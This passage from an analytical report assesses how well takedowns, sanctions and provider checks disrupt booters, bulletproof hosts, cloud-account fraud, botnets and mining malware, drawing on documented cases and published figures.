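which is a fall of 39 percent. The raw fall is 44 percent, and the model attributes the rest to season and trend.

The effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no statistically significant effect on any of the four counts. A smaller operation in 2018, which seized 15 domains, also reduced attacks for only a few weeks.

Even the first wave's effect may be overstated, because the wave began eleven days before Christmas. By the same model's estimate, the Hopscotch count fell 37 percent and NETSCOUT's UDP count fell 18 percent the previous Christmas, when there was no such operation. These falls are about as large as those after the seizures. The other two counts showed no significant change that Christmas, whereas all four fell in 2022, so the researchers think the seizures probably had some effect. But they treat the measured effect as an upper limit, which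 seems right, because two Christmases of data are too few to cleanly separate the effect of the seizures from that of the holiday.

A worldwide seizure is harder to evaluate than an earlier British advertising campaign, because it leaves no unaffected country for comparison. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts, shown only in Britain, warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. According to research that Vu and colleagues summarise, attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, and the difference disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

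### Stark Industries from sanctions to seizure

Stark Industries Solutions was a hosting company registered in Britain and owned by two Moldovan brothers. It opened two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and its servers became a major source of DDoS attacks by pro-Russian groups. *One Step Ahead* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, uses the public registry of European internet addresses to trace what happened to the business.

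In April 2025, IP addresses Stark used in Russia began moving to a newly founded Russian company. On 8 May, the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported, citing a leaked document, that the EU planned to sanction the brothers. On 13 May, a new Moldovan company appeared in the registry, and by 16 May it held Stark's network number, the identifier other networks use to route traffic to a host.

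The EU sanctioned Stark and the brothers on 20 May. Nine days later the business announced a new name, THE.Hosting, and its addresses began moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". The leak gave the owners twelve days' warning, but they had probably expected sanctions already, since the April transfers came before the leak.

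The EU also left out companies that Stark depended on. The sanctions text names Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, but Recorded Future's registry analysis found that the EU had not sanctioned it. *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), an article on Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity, reports that the EU did sanction PQ.Hosting. Recorded Future's analysis is more specific about who was listed and is probably right. Krebs also found, as the analysis had not, that the EU had left out MIRhosting, a Dutch company that had long connected Stark to the internet and whose employees seemed to be managing the renamed business.

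Malicious traffic continued. Tech Times reported that between August and November 2025, the security company GreyNoise observed a "seamless migration" from Stark's old network to WorkTitans, with nearly identical patterns of scanning and attack. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant found that WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the networks most used in pro-Russian attacks on Danish government bodies during the week of municipal elections in November. MIRhosting said its own investigation found no indication that anyone had used the services it controlled to influence the elections.

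Some of Stark's customers may still have left. A reader who runs servers commented under KrebsOnSecurity's article that malicious traffic from Stark had dropped sharply and reappeared at unrelated hosts. This is an anecdote, but it is compatible with GreyNoise's finding if only some customers moved.

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, Dutch financial-crime investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men, whom KrebsOnSecurity describes as co-owners of two related hosting companies. Investigators suspect them of breaking sanctions law by providing resources to a sanctioned business. Both are presumed innocent unless convicted. One of them, MIRhosting's founder, told reporters that the move to the new name was not meant to evade sanctions, and that the hardware and customers had changed hands before the sanctions appeared.

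The sanctions hardly interrupted the service, but they provided the legal basis for seizing the machines a year later.

### Virtualine and the loss of network numbers

In October 2026, the FBI seized the main domain of Virtualine, a Russian-speaking bulletproof host. Dutch police removed dozens of its physical servers from a data centre in Limburg. This took hundreds of virtual servers offline and gave the police data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. Police said they were following up on those customers, but nobody had announced any arrests when TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* appeared.

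Within hours, Virtualine posted an open letter on a second domain. Its author wrote that the company "could rebrand, build a new website, and carry on", perhaps in a day or less, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals*. An operator has a motive to reassure customers after a raid, and a new website wouldn't bring back the seized machines or undo the police's access to customer data.

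However, Virtualine had advertised that it could survive police action. Since March 2026 it had sold an extra protection plan, promising to restart a customer's server under a different company if the police made inquiries. It is unclear whether it ever did so.

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, attributed to Virtualine almost a fifth of the illicit money that reached bulletproof hosts in its 2026 data, according to *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine*. TRM cautioned that the FBI's action had disrupted Virtualine without shutting it down. Silent Push, a threat-intelligence company, found that parts of a network linked to Virtualine remained reachable, although few other networks still had a route to it.

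Silent Push also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their network numbers in the previous twelve months. Such a host can get a new number in two to five business days and move the same addresses to it, according to a November 2025 joint advisory by American, British and other agencies, which Help Net Security also cites. A host that lost its number once a year and took five business days to replace it would be offline for about 2 percent of the working year. The count doesn't show how many of the 50 came back, and some may have given up their numbers voluntarily to rebrand.

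### Sanctions on hosts inside Russia

Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a Russian bulletproof host, in November 2025. It had served ransomware gangs and other criminals for almost a decade. The National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan and launch attacks. It published this a day after the announcement, so its prediction isn't evidence that they did.

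American prosecutors had already indicted three of the people behind Media Land in December 2024. According to The Record, the indictment lists 44 victims with losses of $62 million, and an official said the defendants operated from an "overseas safe haven". KrebsOnSecurity wrote years earlier that operators of bulletproof hosts were unlikely to be arrested while they stayed in Russia. Sanctions against such a host work mainly by forbidding other companies to supply or connect it.

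The effect of sanctions depends on which companies they bind. The United States sanctioned Aeza, another Russian host, in July 2025. In early November, Recorded Future (2025) still listed it among the high-risk networks that got data-centre services or connections from aurologic, a German company. American sanctions don't bind German companies as directly as they bind American ones. Aeza therefore still had a route to the internet about four months after it was sanctioned, though the listing doesn't measure whether its customers were attacking more or fewer people than before.

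### Comparing the levers

The table sets out how long each type of action interrupted the activity and what came back.

| Lever | Case | Interruption | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of network connection | McColo, 2008 | Spam fell by half to three quarters | Spam recovered in about four months, but the host did not |
| Loss of network number | 50 bulletproof hosts, 2025–26 | Varies by host | A new number takes two to five business days |
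| Domain seizure | 48 booters, December 2022 | Attacks fell for up to six weeks | 25 sites returned, with a median delay of 19 hours |
| Repeated domain seizure | 11 booters, May 2023 | No significant fall in attacks | All 11 returned, with a median delay of 42 hours |
| Sanctions | Stark Industries, May 2025 | No lasting disruption | New name within nine days |
| Sanctions | Aeza, July 2025 | Unclear | Still connected through Germany in November |
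| Seizure of domain and machines | Virtualine, October 2026 | Hundreds of virtual servers offline | Operator claimed it could rebrand in a day or less |
| Seizure of machines with arrests | Stark's successor, May 2026 | More than 800 servers offline | Unclear |

The rows don't allow a fair comparison between levers because they track different things. The McColo row covers spam, the booter rows cover attacks and websites, and the Stark row covers a company. Authorities also tend to combine levers. The first wave of booter takedowns came with criminal charges against six people in the United States and an arrest in Britain, so some of the 23 sites that stayed down may have done so because their operators were in custody or feared arrest.

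The effect of arrests is therefore the hardest to isolate. In a later operation, Polish police arrested four booter administrators, several of whom had run sites that American authorities had already seized, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. Losing a domain evidently hadn't persuaded them to stop. Arrest should keep an individual business down for longer because it removes the person who would rebuild the site, but it is possible only if the operator lives in a country where police will arrest them.

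Police also need a long time to prepare. Dutch police spent two years preparing to seize 127 servers from the bulletproof host XHost (Techzine, 2025, *Dutch police capture 127 bulletproof cybercrime servers*). In November 2025, they took 250 servers from another host, which had been running since 2022 and had come up in more than 80 investigations (Paganini, 2025, *Dutch police takes down bulletproof hosting hub linked to 80+ cybercrime cases*). LolekHosted had operated since 2014 when Polish police seized its servers and arrested five administrators in 2023 (Cybersecurity Help, *Alleged LolekHosted bulletproof service operator charged in the US*).

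These are long survival times for companies that sold to criminals, and short interruptions look even shorter by comparison. A booter site that was down for 19 hours after the first wave was offline for about 0.6 percent of the 142 days between the two waves. As with MaxiDed, the survival times cover only hosts that the police eventually caught.

### Cheap replacement or incomplete action

Criminal activity may recover quickly because criminals can cheaply replace whatever they lose, or because the authorities left something important in place. A more thorough operation would keep the activity down if the first one was incomplete, but the activity would soon return if replacement is cheap.

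The evidence from booters mostly supports the first explanation. A domain name costs around ten dollars, and an operator can have a new one working within hours. Incomplete action could also explain why attacks recovered, since police left about half the booters running, including some large ones. But the large ones left running did not take over the seized sites' customers. They stayed roughly the same size or kept growing as before. Vu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small booters setting up, so new sellers could evidently enter the market within weeks.

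Stark fits the second explanation better, because the sanctions took little that its owners had to replace. It kept its IP addresses, which are much harder to replace than a name, and the Dutch company that connected it remained free to do so. McColo falls between the two explanations, because the spammers had to find new control servers but still had their hijacked computers.

The May 2026 seizure was a more thorough action against the same network, so it could help distinguish between the two explanations for the first recovery. If traffic stays down, the network probably recovered the first time mainly because the earlier action was incomplete. Tech Times expects customers to move to other tolerant hosts within days, in which case Stark's successor could close for good while the attacks continued from elsewhere.

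Residential proxy customers had already made a similar shift. NetNut gained many customers after Google took legal action against its largest competitor, IPIDEA, in early 2026, according to a researcher quoted in KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). The FBI seized NetNut's domains in July. Closing one seller doesn't fully cut off buyers while others remain open.

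Little is known about how many buyers give up instead of moving to another seller. Visits to the seized booters and their replacements fell far more than attacks did, possibly because casual users quit while heavy users found other sellers, or equally because most users moved to new brands that the researchers weren't tracking. The landing page recorded 653,107 internet addresses, three quarters of them from visits to only one seized site, but addresses don't match people one to one, and someone who never came back may have stopped or bought elsewhere. Virtualine's customer records could help show how many buyers quit if the Dutch police can trace what those 3,000 customers did next, or let researchers do so, as they did with MaxiDed's records.

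## Cloud and server accounts opened under false names

Some criminals rent servers directly from legitimate providers under false names, so seizing a criminal host doesn't stop them. Prosecutors and security researchers have documented a few of these people in detail, often including which check the person got past and which one stopped them.

### An impostor at Amazon

In 2016, Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, opened a cloud account with Amazon Web Services (AWS) in his own name and used it to mine cryptocurrency. AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services*.

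In 2017, the owner of a criminal forum gave Ho the personal and card details of about 70 people. One of them was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the American video-game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's online American Express account, and on 3 November he opened a new AWS account in Merrill's name. AWS shut him out on 27 January 2018, 85 days later. By then he had used about $5.2 million of computing power.

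AWS suspended the account for identity verification more than once and reinstated it each time after he sent documents, so the check repeatedly failed to stop him.

The failure to enforce payment cost AWS more. Ho used about $0.1 million of service in November and $1.87 million in December. The charges to Merrill's card failed, but Ho persuaded AWS to keep the machines running. In January he used another $3.21 million, or about $119,000 a day. If the December bill was due at the start of January, AWS provided about 62 percent of the total after that bill went unpaid.

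The account ended after AWS repeatedly emailed "Merrill" about payment and couldn't reach him, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mined Over Matter* (2024). Stolen cards usually come to light when the cardholder disputes a charge. Merrill's financial staff, however, paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, which announced American charges against Ho in October 2019. Prosecutors also alleged that he persuaded cloud companies to raise his limits and defer his bills, and that he was briefly one of AWS's largest customers by volume.

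Ho's $5.2 million account is a poor guide to what a stolen identity usually yields, because his other accounts yielded much less. He got about $250,000 of service from Google as Merrill. He got $21 from AWS using another man's identity, according to The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. AWS may have recognised him, or a games executive may have been a more believable buyer of large amounts of computing power.

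Singaporean police began investigating in March 2019 and arrested Ho that September, 20 months after AWS suspended the account. In June 2022 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The charges he admitted included unauthorised access to computers and drug use, so the sentence was not for the cloud fraud alone.

### A training company with no students

Charles Parks of Omaha, Nebraska, made less effort to hide his identity. Between January and August 2021 he opened accounts with two cloud companies under various names, registering some accounts with email addresses from businesses he ran, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. He took more than $3.5 million worth of service and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He falsely told one provider that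 he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students.

Prosecutors didn't name the providers. One, in Seattle, lost $2.5 million, and the other, in Redmond, Washington, lost more than $969,000. DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* notes that AWS is based in Seattle and Microsoft in Redmond.

Parks allegedly opened five accounts at one provider. Twice he was using a new one within a day of the provider suspending the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", Reddick reported in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. This was probably the Seattle company, in which case he got about $500,000 of service per account. The provider had trouble keeping him out after suspending his accounts.

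Parks also needed more from the providers than a new customer normally gets. According to the indictment, which Toulas (2024) quotes, he repeatedly asked for machines with graphics chips and launched tens of thousands of them. He also obtained deferred billing and deflected questions about his usage and unpaid balances, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar Cryptojacking Case*. The providers therefore failed mainly in reviewing his requests for capacity and credit. Stricter identity checks might not have helped much, because Parks was an accountable human with businesses in his own country, and the prospect of arrest didn't deter him.

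Suspensions for nonpayment ended at least two of the accounts, but it is unclear why the whole scheme stopped in August 2021. Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years later. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

For each dollar of service he took, Parks mined about

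$1.0 million / $3.5 million ≈ $0.29

The indictment's figure of just over $970,000 works out to 28 cents on the dollar. A customer who paid for the same machines would have lost about 71 cents of each dollar, which fits Microsoft's general observation that cloud mining is profitable only for people who don't pay for the cloud.

Ho probably did no better. He acquired ether worth between S$818,000 and S$2.14 million at the time and consumed about S$7.5 million of service, which works out to 11 to 29 cents of ether per dollar of service. The range is rough because prosecutors said he used stolen service for only part of the mining, and the American indictment also mentions other cryptocurrencies.

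These ratios are presumably based on the prices that providers charge for the service. The providers' costs were probably lower, especially if some of the machines would otherwise have been idle.

### 130,000 accounts worth a few cents each

Many cloud companies give new users a small free allowance or a limited trial. A group that researchers call PurpleUrchin used software to open accounts in bulk and mined cryptocurrency on these allowances. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, reported more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 2,000 at Heroku and 900 at Buddy, all services for building or running software.

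Less than three months later, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, reported more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 at Heroku. Unit 42 had obtained more than 250 gigabytes of the group's files, which probably explains much of the difference between the two counts. Researchers without such files could easily underestimate an operation like this by a factor of 40.

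At its peak in November 2022, the group opened three to five GitHub accounts a minute. If the software kept up that rate all day, it would have opened 4,320 to 7,200 accounts. Morin found that the group used each GitHub project for only a day or two. If each account had one project, the formula *N* = *a* × *p* × *T* gives about 4,300 to 14,400 accounts in use at once. The pass rate *p* is unknown because the researchers counted the accounts the software opened but not its failed attempts.

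A free GitHub account provided only 2,000 minutes of computing a month, about 33 hours, on a machine with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Morin estimated that the group needed several thousand accounts to earn $137, and that a paying customer would have paid GitHub about $103,000 for the same work. The group therefore earned 0.13 cents per dollar of computing, around 200 times less than Parks earned. At Morin's estimate of $15 a month per account, $103,000 corresponds to roughly 6,900 accounts, which earned about 2 cents each.

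It's hard to see why anyone would bother for so little money. Morin suggested the group might have been practising on obscure coins before moving to more valuable ones.

Some accounts also had unpaid bills, and Unit 42 believes the group opened those accounts with fake or stolen cards. One of the largest balances it found was $190, although it suspected there were larger ones it couldn't see.

The automated test at sign-up, which is supposed to keep software out, failed. Morin couldn't tell whether GitHub then removed individual accounts or the group deleted them on reaching the free limit. Unit 42 traced the group's activity back to August 2019, more than three years before its report. It placed the group in South Africa but identified nobody, and neither report mentions an arrest.

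### A customer who apparently paid

In May 2026, European police took down First VPN, a service that hid its customers' locations by routing their traffic through its servers. It had advertised on criminal forums since 2014. Europol said the service had come up in almost all of its investigations in recent years, according to CyberScoop.

In July, the United States sanctioned First VPN and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi. He had used at least two false names to buy servers from companies that might otherwise have refused him because of complaints about the service, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*.

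A host can refuse a customer with a bad record only if it recognises the customer, and that check failed here. The Treasury doesn't accuse Rashevskyi of cheating hosts out of money, so he presumably paid them. If so, complaints would have been the hosts' main warning, as they were for MaxiDed's servers.

The evidence in this case is the weakest of the four. The Treasury didn't say how many servers Rashevskyi bought under false names or how long each one lasted. The twelve-year figure is for his whole business, and any single account may have lasted only weeks. The claims also haven't been tested in court, since sanctions don't require a trial. The sanctions freeze any property he has in the United States, but the Treasury announced no arrest.

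### Persuading staff or automating sign-ups

| Case | Service per account | Check that failed | What ended the accounts | Outcome for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, 2017–18 | $5.2 million at most, $21 at least | Identity documents, then payment | Unanswered emails about unpaid bills | Ten years in prison |
| Parks, 2021 | About $500,000 at one provider | Review of requests for capacity and credit | Suspension for nonpayment, in at least two cases | A year and a day in prison |
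| PurpleUrchin, 2019–22 | Unpaid balances of up to about $190 | Automated test at sign-up | Removal or the free limit | Nobody publicly identified |
| First VPN, 2014–26 | Unknown | Refusal of a customer with a bad record | Police takedown of the service | Sanctions |

It would take about 27,000 accounts worth $190 each to match Ho's main AWS account. PurpleUrchin opened several times that many, but most were worth much less than $190. Thousands of two-core machines at different companies suit work that splits into small independent pieces, such as mining, but they can't replace a few racks of graphics chips for running a large language model. That requires fast chips with a lot of memory close together, which is nearer to what Parks obtained.

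Ho and Parks each needed a believable reason for wanting such machines. Both also had to keep dealing with the providers, asking for more capacity and explaining why they hadn't paid. This took skill and time, and it gave the providers several chances to refuse. PurpleUrchin's operators avoided all of this because nobody reviews a free account by hand, but free accounts brought them only tiny returns.

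The cases don't establish that staff are easier to fool than software. Ho and Parks are known because they succeeded on a large scale, and similar requests that reviewers turned down would have left no court record.

Fox Tempest, a more recent group, falls between the two patterns. It sold criminals code-signing certificates, which make malware look like trustworthy software. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service*, Microsoft said the group had set up hundreds of accounts and subscriptions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft disrupted the group in May 2026, so it was evidently still possible to open hundreds of Azure accounts well after the Parks case.

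Mass sign-ups may depend on fewer people than the number of accounts suggests. Microsoft saw sign-up traffic fall by about 60 percent after it acted against one large seller of fake accounts. These were Microsoft accounts in general, and few of them may have involved cloud computing. As with the booter seizures, the immediate fall is weak evidence that traffic stayed down.

### Quotas and deferred billing

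If a provider sets a quota, or cap, on what an account may run, the most it can lose on that account is roughly

*L* = *q* × *t*

where *q* is the value of service that the quota allows per day and *t* is the number of days before the provider stops an account that doesn't pay. Deferred billing raises *t*, and a successful request for more capacity raises *q*. Ho got both. If AWS had held him to, say, $1,000 a day, he could have taken at most $85,000 in 85 days, even with a perfect false identity. Payment in advance would bring *t* close to zero.

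These controls don't depend on knowing who the customer is, but they burden honest customers. A start-up that suddenly succeeds needs more machines at once and may not have the cash to pay in advance. Providers therefore make exceptions, and both large frauds involved exceptions.

Quotas can also miss abuse. AWS requires approval when a customer wants more of certain resources, but *AWS's Hidden Threat* (Brucato, 2024) describes a mining operation that never triggered this requirement, even though it could cost victims more than $10,000 a day.

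It is unclear how much the large providers have tightened their quotas and rules on deferred billing since Ho and Parks. The Register reported that Microsoft has required explicit approval for mining on Azure since 2022. In 2021, Microsoft had allowed mining on certain types of subscription. The new rule gives Microsoft a clearer reason to close an account, but a customer who lies about training 10,000 students can also lie about mining.

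Morin noted that, before researchers discovered PurpleUrchin, some companies with free tiers had already made sign-up slower and others had started to require a valid card. The group got past several of these defences. A year later, Clark (2023), in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, reported that miners were using Google's AI platform through free access that came with online courses. A card check on the ordinary trial does little to stop miners if the company also gives away computing power without one.

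### What a handful of prosecutions cannot show

None of these cases gives a pass rate. Nobody has published how many false names AWS rejected in the months when it accepted Ho's, and his $21 account is one of the few partial failures on record. Providers could supply these figures, but their public reports mostly cover other topics. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) has chapters on software vulnerabilities, stolen identities and malicious insiders, but none on fraudulent sign-ups. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) gives the number of automated sign-ups Microsoft blocked but not the number that got through, and calculating a pass rate requires both.

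Large losses are also overrepresented in court cases, because a provider has good reason to call the police over a $3 million loss but will probably write off a $300 one. The typical fraudulent account is therefore likely to be much smaller and shorter-lived than the ones Ho and Parks ran.

Prosecution is also slow. With delays like those before Ho and Parks were arrested, someone who defrauded a cloud company in 2025 might not appear in court until 2027 or 2028. The lack of a comparable case from the past two years is therefore weak evidence that the checks have improved.

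The largest gap in the evidence is about customers who use a false name, pay on time and attract no complaints. Court records would look the same whether there were very few of them or a great many.

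## Botnets, cryptojacking and stolen cloud credentials

Hosts' checks on buyers don't affect criminals who hijack computers or use stolen cloud logins. If theft supplied the same computing power as a rented server, stricter checks would mostly push criminals towards theft. The benefit of stricter checks therefore depends on what computing power criminals can steal.

### Counting machines whose addresses change

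Researchers often measure a botnet by sinkholing it. Hijacked machines regularly contact a control server for instructions, usually by looking up a domain name. Researchers or police who take over that domain can point it at their own server, called a sinkhole, and log every machine that makes contact. If the botnet's operator rents the machines out, researchers can also become customers and record what is offered.

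Neither method gives a reliable count. In October 2025 a security researcher registered an unclaimed domain name that machines in the Aisuru botnet were looking up, and received more than 700,000 requests within hours (Krebs on Security, 2025). Benjamin Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxy networks, said the requests couldn't establish the botnet's size because only a small portion of the infected devices sent them, and those devices did so repeatedly.

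Most counts are of internet addresses, and a home's address can change whenever its internet provider assigns a new one. Suppose a botnet always has 10,000 machines online, each machine gets a new address once a week, and each stays infected for three months before another takes its place. Over a year, an observer could log

10,000 × 52 = 520,000 addresses

About 40,000 different machines would have taken part, but a criminal could never have used more than 10,000 at once. Counts of IP addresses can also be too low, because several infected devices in one home usually share an IP address.

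The residential proxy service 911 S5 operated from 2014 to July 2022. In May 2024, U.S. authorities announced the arrest of its alleged administrator, YunHe Wang. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes "millions" of home computers linked to more than 19 million unique IP addresses. The Hacker News (2024) reported those addresses as 19 million infected devices.

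Frappier, Plante and Joly (2022), in *Illegitimate residential proxy services*, found a much smaller number. They used a paid subscription to record the machines the service offered between November 2021 and April 2022, and counted 118,804 addresses. Krebs on Security (2022) identified the service as 911. The Justice Department's figure is about 160 times larger, partly because it covers eight years instead of five and a half months. The 118,804 addresses are also a running total, so fewer machines may have been available at any one time, unless the researchers' scans missed many.

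The United States had the most machines in the researchers' count but only 613,841 of the 19 million addresses, about 3 percent. This may be because American homes keep the same address for longer, so each machine there added fewer addresses.

SocksEscort, a proxy service that ran on hijacked routers, had a similar gap. It had offered about 369,000 addresses since the summer of 2020, but listed only about 8,000 infected routers in February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Authorities Disrupt SocksEscort Proxy Botnet Exploiting 369,000 IPs Across 163 Countries* (2026). That is about 2 percent of the total. Two months earlier, its website had advertised more than 35,900 proxies. It is unclear whether the network had shrunk or the seller had exaggerated.

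### The largest networks of 2025 and 2026

Police and company figures for the size of the biggest networks are even less certain, and figures for the same network can differ by a factor of ten or more.

| Network | Published size | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| BadBox 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Over 1 million devices |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | At least 3 million devices | 1 to 4 million for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone |
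| NetNut | At least 2 million devices | About 11 million addresses |
| Sality | 11 million addresses | – |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | At least 10 million other devices also cut off |
| ASOCKS | 17 million devices | About 190,000 in one botnet that supplied it |

BadBox 2.0 consisted of TV boxes and other devices that came with malware already installed. The higher figure comes from Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), and the lower one from HUMAN Security, one of Google's research partners, as PC Gamer noted. The two companies may have counted different devices or different periods.

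In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted the four botnets in the second row, which had launched record DDoS attacks. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) attributes more than 2 million of their 3 million devices to Kimwolf. The range of one to four million for Kimwolf and Aisuru comes from Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). Because that range is so wide, the combined total is only a rough minimum.

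The device estimate for NetNut comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), which calls making such estimates "extremely challenging". The address count is an October 2025 figure from Spur, a company that tracks proxies. Two proxy companies told Krebs on Security that Spur had overstated their growth or size, and Spur withdrew an earlier set of figures that had mixed in a different kind of address.

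In September 2026, American and European authorities sinkholed Sality, a 23-year-old botnet linked to 11 million IP addresses (Ahmed, 2026, *Sality Botnet Linked to 11 Million IPs Disrupted After 23 Years*). If those addresses accumulated over even a few years, far fewer machines were probably online at once.

The XCPE figures are Google's estimates. A Chinese manufacturer loaded malware onto the TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Google expected the takedown to also cut the operators off from other infected devices. Brundage called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative".

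The figures for ASOCKS, a proxy service that Dutch police disrupted, are the furthest apart. The Dutch authorities gave the figure of 17 million, while BGR's *Huge Botnet Linked To Russia Infected Over 10 Million Devices* says the botnet HUMAN found in 2024 had 190,000 devices. That botnet may have been only one of many sources of devices for ASOCKS, but anyone announcing a takedown also has a reason to prefer the larger number.

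Even the smallest of these networks had more machines than any criminal in the earlier cases rented. But TV boxes, routers and cameras are weak machines, even less suited to running a large language model than PurpleUrchin's small free ones were. The botnets mostly provide bandwidth and IP addresses. One attack from Aisuru and Kimwolf reached 31.4 terabits per second but lasted only 35 seconds.

The addresses are also much cheaper than MaxiDed's servers. SocksEscort charged $15 a month for 30 proxies and $200 for 5,000, or between 4 and 50 cents each.

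### What a decade of mining malware earned

Cryptocurrency mining uses a hijacked computer's processor instead of its IP address and leaves a record of payments. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and kept the 1.2 million that were mining programs or helped run them. They examined the files and ran them in isolation to find the wallets that received the proceeds.

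Most miners join a pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the reward. Several pools publish what they have paid each wallet, so the researchers could look up the earnings. They then grouped samples that shared wallets, servers or other traits into campaigns, each presumably run by one person or group.

Researchers found payments to 2,235 campaigns that mined Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine and whose payments are hard to trace. The campaigns had mined about 741,000 coins, or 4.37 percent of all Monero in circulation. The researchers valued these coins at about $58 million, mostly using the exchange rates on the days of payment.

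The ten largest campaigns earned about 60 percent of the total, and one of them earned 22 percent. Most campaigns earned little. The paper's table lists 2,013 of 2,235 campaigns, or 90 percent, as earning less than 100 coins. The paper's text gives that share as 99 percent, but the table is more likely to be right because it gives the number of campaigns at each level of earnings.

The total is probably too low. It leaves out payouts from MinerGate, a popular mining pool that didn't publish them, although the samples contained nearly 5,000 email addresses used as identifiers there. The study also missed any malware that antivirus companies hadn't noticed. The dollar value is less reliable than the number of coins, because nobody knows when the criminals sold them. One campaign received 42,000 coins worth only $323,000 at the time, while the largest received 164,000 worth $20 million.

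Each infected machine earned very little. After the researchers reported the largest campaign's wallets, a pool operator banned two of them and disclosed how many IP addresses had connected. One wallet had received 1,283.7 coins from 8,099 addresses, or about 0.16 coins per address. This was worth about $9 at $54 a coin, the average rate the researchers used when they had no historical rate. The other wallet received about $4 per address. A machine whose address changed would have been counted more than once, so it would have earned somewhat more than these averages.

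A mining pool could in principle cut off a campaign's income by refusing to pay its wallet. But the largest campaign moved to another pool after the ban, and some pools wouldn't ban wallets at all. MaxiDed had similarly replaced PayPal with other payment methods.

Technical changes to Monero may have done more. Its developers changed the mining method in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019, each time forcing miners to update their software. About 28 percent of all the campaigns were still active after the first change and 11 percent after the second, so roughly three in five of those that survived April had stopped by October. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest that regular changes would discourage criminals by making botnets more expensive to maintain. That is plausible, but Monero's price also fell steeply in 2018, and most campaigns lasted less than a year anyway.

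### Testing the $53 estimate

A widely repeated estimate is that victims pay $53 for every dollar that a thief mines on their cloud machines. It comes from *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), an analysis by the cloud-security company Sysdig. Sysdig studied a group called TeamTNT, which may have been one person, and found ten of the group's wallets. They had received about 40 Monero coins, worth about $8,100. Sysdig then tested the cost of mining one coin on machines rented from Amazon, and the median was about $11,000. From the number of coins and the cost of mining each one, it estimated the victims' bills at $430,000.

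The ratio therefore depends on only two quantities. If *c* is the cost of renting enough computing power to mine one coin and *p* is the coin's price, victims pay

*R* = *c* / *p*

for each dollar mined. With *c* at $11,000 and *p* at about $207, *R* is 53. At a price of $100 it would be 110, and at $400 it would be about 28, without any change in what the thief did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* cautions that there may have been other wallets. Those would raise the totals but not the ratio, because the number of coins cancels out.

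The $430,000 estimate also depends on a weaker assumption, that every victim paid Amazon's prices for the stolen computing time. TeamTNT attacked exposed server software in general, and some of it presumably ran on companies' own machines. A company that already rents a server around the clock pays more only if the thief starts new machines or the extra load triggers an automatic expansion. That figure is therefore what the computing power would have cost to rent, and the victims' actual losses could have been much smaller. Sysdig sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a striking number.

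Other cases had very different ratios of service used to cryptocurrency mined. Parks took about $3.50 of service for each dollar he mined, while PurpleUrchin's free accounts used about $750 of service per dollar. Parks used graphics chips and TeamTNT mined Monero on ordinary processors, so there is no reason to expect one ratio for all cloud mining.

### Stolen logins to cloud and AI services

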